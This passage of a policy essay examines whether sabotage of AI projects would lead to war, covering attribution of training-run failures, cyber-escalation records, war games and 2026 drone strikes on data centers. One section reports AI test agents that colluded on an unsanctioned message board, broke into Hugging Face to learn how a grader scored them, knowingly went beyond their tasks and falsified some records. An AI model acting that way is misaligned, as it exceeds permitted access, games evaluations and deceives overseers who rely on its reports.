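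Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that the defender can correctly attribute. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy is harsher after some signals but may be milder after ambiguous ones.

The model also implies that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always improves deterrence, which Baliga and colleagues regard as some support for the spirit of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The result is weak support for threatening nuclear retaliation against AI sabotage. The model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty, but a saboteur would doubt that the defender wanted to answer a ruined training run with nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out escalation after the retaliation. In *The Case for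 a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues warn that indiscriminate retaliation could hit the wrong party and lead to a catastrophic conflict.

### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

AI companies would face constant false alarms, because large training runs fail so often. Meta's Llama 3 run averaged almost eight unexpected interruptions a day. In 2024, Meta researchers estimated from failure rates on their research clusters that a job using 16,384 chips would fail about every 1.8 hours, and one using 131,072 chips about every 14 minutes. Some faults do not stop the run. When Google trained its first Gemini models, it expected chips that silently produced wrong results to affect the work every week or two, and subtle sabotage might look just like these faults.

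Suppose 1 percent of failures are sabotage, and a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained change to a file, appears in 60 percent of sabotage cases and 5 percent of ordinary faults. Out of 10,000 failures, engineers would see the sign in 60 cases of sabotage and 495 ordinary faults.

| Cause of failure | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ordinary fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
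| All failures | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

The sign appears in 555 cases, 60 of which are sabotage, so seeing it raises the chance of sabotage from 1 percent to about 11 percent. If China were behind 70 percent of all sabotage, the chance that it caused a given failure with this sign would be less than 8 percent.

A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the chance of sabotage to about 59 percent, and a third would raise it to 95 percent. But signs are often related. For example, one buggy software update could change several files, and those changes could look like separate clues.

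The result also depends on how likely officials thought sabotage was beforehand. If American officials believed during a crisis over Taiwan that 20 percent of failures were sabotage, the original sign alone would make them 75 percent sure that this one was. The president would hear a much more alarming estimate even though the engineers had found nothing new.

Missing an attack and blaming a rival for an accident are both dangerous errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. In the example, engineers who relied on the sign would miss 40 of the 100 attacks. If they used a more sensitive test that caught 80 percent of sabotage but also flagged 15 percent of ordinary faults, they would catch 20 more attacks and get 990 more false alarms.

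If the victim doesn't notice an attack, the saboteur can continue, and the victim may later discover a whole campaign at once. A falsely accused government knows it did nothing, so it may see any retaliation as unprovoked aggression, or the accusation as a pretext for a war its rival had already planned.

Harmless activity can look hostile even to people who expect attacks. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The supposed hackers were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. An AI company that ran such tests without telling everyone who watched its network could cause the same confusion, with more dangerous consequences.

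### Attacks that no government ordered

A real attack may have no government behind it. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in California and Israel.

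AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are now another possible culprit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

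The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their test. They recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Many were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

The incident was also hard to investigate. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Their inquiry was also incomplete. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. In September, Defense One (2026) reported that the break-in was much more sophisticated than people had realized.

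If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Chinese investigators could have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers and traced them to an American company that also does defense work. They would have been right about where the attack came from, but could easily have concluded that the US government had ordered it. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, but Chinese investigators would not have been able to read it, and would have had little reason to trust a report that OpenAI had been allowed to redact.

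*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), examines how American officials might handle this kind of uncertainty. It describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency," which began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, roughly a third of them current or former government officials and most of the rest policy analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They were not told who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

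The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favored | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

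These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its help against a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues also found that not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed participants toward more aggressive responses.

The participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. These steps would give investigators more time, but China might mistake a sudden effort to protect military communications for preparation for war.

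The exercise is limited evidence about AI sabotage, because players in a two-hour game do not bear the consequences of their advice, and an attack that kills 26 people creates far more pressure to respond than a failed training run. But the players considered treating the attack as an act of war by China although China had done nothing in the scenario, and a real president might have less than a week to discover the mistake.

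### Whether secrecy makes war less likely

Secrecy makes retaliation for any given act of sabotage less likely, because the victim may never find out who did it. But a government that knows its rival carries out secret sabotage has reason to suspect that rival whenever something breaks. The overall risk of retaliation depends on how many incidents the victim blames on the rival, rightly or wrongly.

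Suppose China sabotages American AI projects ten times, while the same projects have 1,000 serious ordinary failures. Suppose also that each incident the United States blames on China carries a 1 percent risk of war. If China attacked openly, the United States would blame it for all ten attacks and none of the ordinary failures. If China attacked secretly, the United States might trace only three of the attacks to China but also blame it for some of the ordinary failures.

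| How China attacks | Attacks blamed on China | Accidents blamed on China | Total risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Secretly, against a careful victim | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| Secretly, against a suspicious victim | 3 | 12 | 14% |

Under these assumptions, secrecy increases the risk of war if the accidents wrongly blamed on the saboteur outnumber the attacks the victim fails to trace. The threshold is seven accidents, or 0.7 percent of the ordinary failures. Because so few mistakes could raise the risk, AI companies could reduce it by getting better at explaining their own breakdowns.

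In quiet times, governments seem to behave more like the careful victim. The United States waited months to blame Russia for NotPetya and responded with sanctions and indictments. Secrecy probably lowers the risk that occasional sabotage will lead to war then. Secrecy is much more dangerous during a military crisis, when officials expect an attack and have little time to investigate, or after a long campaign has made the victim suspect sabotage everywhere.

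The participants in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI agent. Either government could also use it to explain that a failure was an accident or that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government that had falsely denied sabotage through the channel would have trouble convincing its rival when a later denial was true.

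## Whether states answer cyber attacks with force

A government that traces an attack on an AI project to a rival is likely to respond with military force if the rival used missiles. Its response to a cyber attack is harder to predict, and researchers have looked for evidence in real incidents, surveys and war games.

Healey and Jervis reported in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that no state was known to have responded to another state's cyber attack with military force. The attacks they had in mind included blackouts in Ukraine, the disruption of Britain's health service and the NotPetya malware. None of these destroyed a leading AI project, so it is unclear how far the pattern would extend to an attack that did.

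### Real incidents between rivals

The political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen maintain a collection of publicly reported cyber operations between rival states. They grade each operation's severity from 1, for simple probing, to 10, for mass death, and record whether the target responded with a cyber operation of its own within a year. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) analyzed 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that targets responded this way to about a third of them.

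They sorted the operations by purpose. Disruption means harassment, such as flooding a website with junk traffic. Degradation means damaging or destroying part of the target's networks or their functions, which makes it the category closest to sabotage of an AI project.

| Purpose | Operations | Drew a cyber reply within a year | Drew a reply at level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 41 (28%) | 22 (15%) |
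| Disruption | 89 | 30 (34%) | 7 (8%) |
| Degradation | 35 | 17 (49%) | 6 (17%) |

States replied to sabotage much more often than to spying, but about half of the sabotage drew no online reply. No reply reached levels 7 to 10, which imply deaths or lasting damage on a national scale. Most of the replies at level 4 or above were American counterattacks against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions.

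Of the 88 replies to cyber operations in Valeriano and Jensen's table, 30 were more severe than the original operation, 39 were equally severe, and 19 were milder. These figures support their claim that replies are rarely more severe, but less clearly than they suggest. Only one of the 28 replies to operations at severity level 4 or above was more severe. The other 29 more severe replies followed operations at levels 1 to 3. This is somewhat reassuring about larger attacks, although a mild attack leaves more room for a harsher reply.

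Only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. This is discouraging for a government that hopes sabotage will persuade a rival to halt its AI project, but a government that only wants to destroy work or gain time does not need the rival's agreement.

Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes an update that extends the collection to 433 incidents through 2020, still with none above level 6. Level 4 incidents more than doubled, to 115, and their share rose from about a fifth to more than a quarter. The article also mentions Iran's later destructive cyber operations against Albania, a NATO member. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

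These records leave out attacks and replies that stayed secret. They also count any operation within a year as a reply, even if the government had already planned it, and they can miss replies that come later. For example, the attacks that American officials blamed on Iran in 2012 came more than two years after the discovery of Stuxnet.

Researchers disagree about what the incidents mean partly because they define "escalation" differently. Cyber conflict can intensify for years without anyone using armed force. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) classified 33 cases as escalatory and 15 as not. It found more escalation than most earlier studies because it counted hacking campaigns that got worse without coming close to armed conflict.

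Healey and Jervis think cyber conflict has intensified. The Pentagon's central force for cyber operations had no members in 1988, about 25 in 1998, 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Some of this growth reflects how much more of the world is online, but governments also became bolder with old techniques. In 2008, foreign hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns but only collected information. In 2016, Russia tried to influence the election by releasing emails its hackers had stolen.

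### How much the absence of war proves

Thirty-five acts of degradation without a military response are too few to measure a small risk. If each act had an independent 2 percent chance of starting a war, there would still be a 49 percent chance of seeing no war. At 8 percent per act, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk as high as 8 percent, but it is too short to distinguish 2 percent from 0.2 percent.

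That distinction matters to a would-be saboteur. In the earlier illustration, a leader who put a low value on stopping the rival would find the fairly effective covert sabotage worthwhile only if it added less than half a percentage point to the chance of war. Ruling out a risk that large with reasonable confidence would take about 600 similar operations without a war.

The operations were also mostly mild, with only 15 of the 272 reaching level 5 or 6. Governments may have avoided the ones most likely to provoke a war. War on the Rocks describes an argument that deterrence and tacit bargaining have together put an upper limit on what states are willing to attempt. If so, the peaceful outcomes are weak evidence of how states would respond to attacks above that limit.

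Governments may have avoided very damaging cyber attacks because they feared war. If so, that fear already deters serious sabotage, as the claim that no one will attack AI data centers requires. But if they avoided such attacks because hacking rarely achieves much, a government that found a more effective way to use it might not hold back.

Valeriano and Jensen favor the second explanation, that states use aggressive cyber tactics sparingly mainly because the tactics don't work well. There is also some evidence for the first. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, President Trump told his homeland security adviser in 2017 that the adviser and his cyber options "are going to get me in a war." Both motives probably operate, and public records of incidents can't separate them because they don't include attacks that a president rejected.

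### Why hacking has rarely led to violence

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, two American scholars of cyber conflict, called cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation" in a 2019 article. As Healey and Jervis summarize their argument, the right cyber weapon may not be ready when a crisis begins, and its effects are uncertain and often small. Using it can reveal a weakness that the victim then repairs. The victim also has few military options that seem suitable as a response.

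The first three of these reasons apply fairly well to AI projects, whose equipment changes quickly and whose engineers can often restart a ruined training run. The last applies less well, because a government that had lost a major AI project would have an obvious target of the same kind in the attacker's own data centers. Bombing them would still be an enormous step, but it would look like a response to the attack.

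Leaders have also used hacking as a substitute for violence. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes because they might have killed about 150 people, but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond with violence. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, floods of junk traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen consider this much better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases.

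In both cases, a government answered a physical provocation with a cyber attack. The cases are good evidence that a cyber attack can satisfy a government's wish to hit back, but weaker evidence about how a government would respond to one. Still, they suggest that an American president who wanted to punish China for sabotaging an AI project would find sabotage in return attractive.

The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel launched an air strike on a building because Hamas hackers worked there. The Israeli military said it had already stopped an attempted cyber attack by Hamas, the armed group that then ruled Gaza.

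The strike is a poor guide to how nuclear powers would respond to each other's cyber attacks. Hamas was not a state and could not threaten Israel with nuclear retaliation. The two sides were already fighting that weekend, with hundreds of rockets fired from Gaza and Israeli air strikes across the territory, so one more strike did not start a war. The case is more relevant to a conflict that has already begun. If the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, either might treat the other's hackers, or the data centers they relied on, as ordinary military targets.

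### How a crisis could change the pattern

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have usually worked as a pressure release in quiet times, but they think this depends on the circumstances and could reverse. In their account, an unusually reckless cyber attack might itself cause a crisis. More frequent crises might also tempt governments to try more aggressive operations, which victims would be less willing to tolerate. In an acute crisis, when war already seemed likely, each side might want to use its cyber weapons before the other did. Healey and Jervis call this last possibility the "Escalation Inversion," because the tools that relieved pressure in peacetime would now add to it.

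Cyber weapons are particularly tempting to use early because an attacker can lose access to the rival's systems at any time. Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, and his co-author warned that the United States and Russia would have strong incentives to use cyber and space weapons heavily at the start of a major conflict, partly because such attacks would directly kill few people.

A race to superintelligence could create similar pressure even without troop movements, because a government that was falling behind might expect to lose its access to the rival's data centers and, with it, its last chance to sabotage them.

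The strategist Lawrence Freedman points out that a surprise attacker has to turn the initial attack into a lasting political gain, while the victim can respond with conventional forces even before it has repaired its systems. His argument is strong when the attacker wants territory, but weaker when the attacker wants only to delay a project, since the delay is itself the gain.

There is little direct evidence about how cyber attacks would affect a crisis between the United States and China. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) notes that studies have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. But at the time, the two countries had not faced a serious military crisis since both had built advanced cyber forces. Buchanan and Cunningham worry that one side might mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first. Michael Fischerkeller,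 who helped develop the theory of persistent engagement, thinks experience supports the claim that cyber operations don't escalate in day-to-day competition. But he writes for the Atlantic Council that policymakers would be taking a risk if they assumed the same during a crisis or a war.

### What the public would do

In an experiment, unlike in historical records, researchers can change one feature of an attack and keep everything else the same. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider did this in a survey of Americans. They described attacks with the same effects, such as the destruction of a power plant, but varied whether the enemy used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis report that respondents considered the cyber attack less severe than a physical attack that did identical damage, and were far more reluctant to answer it with force.

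Kreps and Schneider called this a firebreak, a sharp division in people's minds between hacking and physical attack. If leaders think the same way, destroying an AI data center by hacking would carry less risk of war than doing the same damage with a bomb. This also counts against the idea that governments judge attacks only by the harm they do.

The public does not decide whether to use force, however. A president may know things the public doesn't and may worry about looking weak. Survey respondents also haven't suffered the attack they are asked about, whereas a real attack on a power plant would cut off their electricity. People are more familiar with physical attacks, from films and history, and their attitude to cyber attacks could change after one that caused obvious suffering.

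Healey and Jervis find the survey worrying, because a foreign government would have more reason to carry out a cyber attack if it learned that Americans would not take one very seriously. This is the same logic as the stability-instability paradox. The survey therefore supports the view that a cyber attack is likely, but unlikely to lead to war.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on crisis games and a larger survey experiment. In the games, players making decisions for Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically instead of launching cyber attacks. The survey recruited 800 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 52 percent chose to calm the crisis, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose more aggressive options.

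Some researchers have concluded from simulations and surveys that having cyber options helps leaders calm a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, says this goes beyond the evidence, because the studies did not test whether using a cyber operation in a military crisis makes the crisis less dangerous. A player's choice to hack rather than bomb shows a desire for restraint, but not how the target country would react.

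### War games with nuclear weapons

In the largest relevant set of war games, 580 players formed 115 teams, each leading a country with nuclear weapons (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). The games took place online and at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15 percent described themselves as experts on cyber issues and 16 percent as experts on nuclear issues.

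Each team of four to six players acted as a national cabinet. Their country disputed a region with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbor. In the milder scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized the region. In the more severe one, it invaded, readied its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions and explained their plans in writing.

The experiment randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a while, and whether the team learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. The results were almost the reverse of what we would expect if fear caused escalation. In that case, the teams that faced the weapon but didn't have one would have behaved most dangerously.

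| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and no vulnerability | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Many vulnerable players said they were more cautious because they weren't sure their own weapons would work. Players with the cyber weapon tended to trust it too much, even though the researchers had described its effects and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms. In the severe crisis, 82 percent of teams that had the cyber weapon but weren't vulnerable used it, as did 92 percent of teams that had the weapon and were vulnerable. More than 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

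Teams often combined hacking with physical force. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the cyber weapon. Players thought hacking was less likely to escalate because it was harder to see, but it also encouraged some to order air strikes they might not otherwise have risked.

These results suggest that the debate over AI sabotage may focus too much on the victim's anger. A government that had secretly gained access to a rival's data centers might become overconfident and add a physical attack, and so start the violence itself. But the games also provide some evidence of restraint, even under extreme pressure. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and only 9 percent did in the severe one.

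Some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving lower-ranking commanders permission to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the decision. This protected their ability to retaliate but made an accidental launch more likely.

The experiment did not test how a government responds to sabotage. Vulnerable teams learned that an enemy could attack their systems, not that it had done so, and no opposing team reacted to anyone's decisions. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically good. If the groups were about equal in size, the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons were only about six teams, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance.

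The games also concerned nuclear command systems, which are far more sensitive targets than a commercial training run. Schneider (2026) later argued that networks that depend on a few central points can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated networks that mix several functions make inadvertent or accidental use of nuclear weapons more likely. An attack on an AI cluster that also supported military command would therefore carry some of the danger that the war games explored.

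### Exercises about AI rivalry

Players of Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, have sometimes attacked the team in the lead. Teams play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying an extremely powerful system. The developers said this concern had grown over time.

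These games are the most direct experimental evidence against the claim that no one will attack, because some players understood what a rival might gain and chose force. But "sometimes" could mean a few games or many. The players also knew that nobody would die, and imagining radically transformative AI for a game encourages people to believe in it more firmly than most cabinets do today.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provides contrary evidence. In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with experienced players, randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was, and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. However, the games concerned AI as a military tool, and a player unmoved by a rival's better targeting software might react very differently to a rival about to gain superintelligence.

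RAND has run exercises that come closer to that situation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

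The participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. Their views on China depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize a crisis with China. Those who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity preferred an understanding with China, even if the United States lost part of its lead.

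RAND's summary mentions actions to counter China's AI progress, which could include sabotage but could equally mean stricter export controls. It does not report that anyone chose to attack Chinese data centers. The more useful result is that people given the same facts disagreed about whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, since a state's motive for sabotage comes from believing that it would.

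RAND's series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Girven describes the series as a way to put "structured feedback into a policy domain that is still largely speculative." The exercises help officials notice what they would need to know, but they were not designed to measure how often a real government would go to war. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues reported, players who suspected China of a cyber attack were ready to treat it as an act of war, but that attack had killed people.

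CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a more recent exercise, held on July 21, 2026, in which Republican and Democratic members of two U.S. House committees played the United States. Their opponent was an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The game was set in an imagined crisis in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and an attack or defense succeeded if it had at least three more tokens on a target than the other side. The American team spread its defenses widely. The AI agent concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days, and later targeted the commercial software used to move military cargo.

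By the third move, the agent was attacking AI systems that schedule cargo, including their training data. The data centers that train leading models were not targets. The attacks helped the simulated Chinese government by delaying American forces, and nobody in the game was trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligence.

Red Kraken is decent evidence that selective disruption would suit China in a crisis over Taiwan, though that evidence comes from an AI agent trained on China's past behavior. The game is of little use for judging whether Washington would respond with force, because the players allocated defenses rather than choosing between sanctions and missiles. CSIS recommends that future games vary the risk of escalation. A game like that would be much more relevant to AI sabotage if members of Congress or former cabinet officials decided how to retaliate.

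### What would show that AI is different

Researchers could use a design like Kreps and Schneider's to test whether states would show the same restraint after an attack on AI as they have after past cyber attacks. Every group would face a cyber attack with the same cost, number of deaths and certainty about who was responsible. The attack would destroy an ordinary cloud business in one version and the country's leading AI project, shortly before an expected breakthrough, in the other. If experienced officials chose military force much more often in the AI version, past restraint would be a poor guide to how states would respond to attacks on AI projects.

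Researchers would need about 60 teams for each version of the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in military responses from 10 to 30 percent. Schneider and colleagues had about that many teams in total, divided among four groups. Having a second team play the attacker would also help, since a decision to retaliate may depend on what the other side says and does next.

A real incident would be more convincing. The United States answered even the very expensive NotPetya attack with sanctions and indictments. If a government used military force after a cyber attack that killed nobody and cost much less than NotPetya, but set back its leading AI project by months, it would probably be because it cared more about its position in the AI race than about the money. If it responded with sanctions or hacking instead, that would be the best evidence yet that the pattern of responding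 without force also holds for attacks on AI.

Records of why a government rejected a destructive cyber operation might show whether its leaders feared war or doubted that the operation would work. If they were confident it would work and rejected it only because of the risk of war, that would support the advocates' case much more strongly than the public record of mild attacks does.

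## What followed physical strikes on data centers and nuclear powers

In 2026, Iran and Ukraine both used drones to strike data centers, even though fear of war should deter such strikes more than it deters hacking. Iran hit data centers belonging to an American company, and Ukraine hit data centers inside Russia. Neither attacker has nuclear weapons, and each was already at war.

Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, but such attacks remained unusual until 2026. In *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), CEOBS, a British charity that studies pollution from war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026.

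### Iran's drones and Amazon

In March 2026, in the first days of a war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources that existed only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had recovered using backups or copies in other regions.

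Amazon promised to replace the damaged equipment. The United States was already at war with Iran, so it is hard to say which, if any, of its later military actions were a response to the attacks on Amazon.

Iran attacked the property of one of America's largest companies even though it had no nuclear weapons, but the property was in the Gulf and the war had already begun. The timing matters because *w*, in the inequality used throughout, is only the risk that an attack adds. A strike that would be reckless in peacetime can therefore be clearly worthwhile during a war. Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of working and is worth 20 units to the attacker, while a major escalation would mean a loss of 1,000. If the strike adds 20 percentage points to the risk of escalation in peacetime, the attacker can expect to lose 182 units. If the two sides are already fighting and the strike adds only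 half a percentage point, the attacker can expect to gain 13.

### Russia and Ukraine bomb each other's data centers

The Russian campaign began on September 23, when an attack on a data center in Kyiv disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Within about two weeks, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies. The Russian Defense Ministry claimed that the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), by the independent Russian outlet Meduza. The ministry also called the attacks "a forced digital detox," which sounds more like an attempt to make civilians miserable than to disrupt military intelligence.

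Ukraine then hit five Russian sites in 11 days. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) gives the dates and places.

| Date | Owner and place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | A fire shut down the whole site, which housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | The strike knocked out part of the site |
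| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The whole site, which housed the third supercomputer, went offline |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Drones hit an AI center that was still under construction |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | The company disclosed little about the damage |

Yandex, often called Russia's Google, used the supercomputers to train AI models. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but had fallen out of the top hundred as sanctions made it hard to upgrade.

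Ukraine's target was unclear for a few hours because the Sasovo data center occupies part of the grounds of a machine-tool plant that works with the defense industry and is under Western sanctions. That evening, President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and "We hit back," according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine thus openly acknowledged attacking a nuclear power's AI infrastructure.

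Retaliation was probably not Ukraine's only motive. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest companies depend on. Ukraine had already been bombing oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. There is no sign that Ukraine feared what Yandex's AI might become, so these were not the kind of preventive attacks that a race to superintelligence might provoke.

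### How much damage the strikes did

The disruption to ordinary life was large. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but within four days it lost the use of all or part of three. Payments failed, courts postponed hearings, and people in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also mentions problems with the services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose.

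Strategists had worried that an attack on AI computers would also cut off civilian services, and the attack at Sasovo did. Ukraine presumably wanted that effect, but a government that only wanted to stop a training run there could hardly have avoided it.

The effect on Russian AI is much less certain. Computing specialists thought all three supercomputers had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The cooling systems use outside air and may have drawn soot into the electronics. They thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. But the specialists were judging from outside, and Yandex had an interest in revealing as little as possible.

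Most services were working again by November 11, although full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The sites hit in October had held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

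These figures are the closest anyone has come to measuring how much bombing can harm an AI developer. A six-month delay would matter a great deal in a close race. But six months is the estimated time needed to repair buildings and equipment, and a company with spare chips elsewhere could resume training much sooner. Yandex was in an unusually bad position because it had lost all its supercomputers and could not easily buy more chips.

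The strikes also had little effect on the international AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russian leaders lost something valuable, but they had no reason to think they had lost their last chance at superintelligence.

### What Russia did next

Russia responded most directly by hitting more Ukrainian data centers. On October 10, two days after the first strike on Yandex, it attacked an internet provider's data center in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv, according to Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026). On October 14, President Vladimir Putin held a cybersecurity meeting but did not mention the strikes in the public part. The next day he told a business group, "They started it. They shouldn't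 have started it."

The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) interpreted Putin's remarks as a warning that Russia was retaliating for the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza thought it was unclear whether he meant those attacks or Russia's own strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Either way, he described a response in kind that had already begun, and he did not threaten a new type of war.

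It isn't clear that Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers more often afterward. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state media report based on Defense Ministry statements, counts five hit in October. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian strikes had damaged at least six in late September alone. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of site, but they don't show an increase. Russia did intensify its bombing of Ukraine's power grid and other key sites that autumn, but it had other reasons to do so, since winter was coming and Ukraine was short of missile interceptors.

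The government put more visible effort into protecting the remaining data centers. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) reports that Russia's digital minister called the attacks "unprecedented" and planned to secure other Yandex sites with the Defense Ministry's help. On November 2, Putin ordered private data center owners to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to keep the country's systems running (The Moscow Times, *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity*, 2026). A ministry recommended building data centers underground. Russian companies looked for space abroad, particularly in Kazakhstan, because nearly 90 percent of domestic cloud capacity was already in use.

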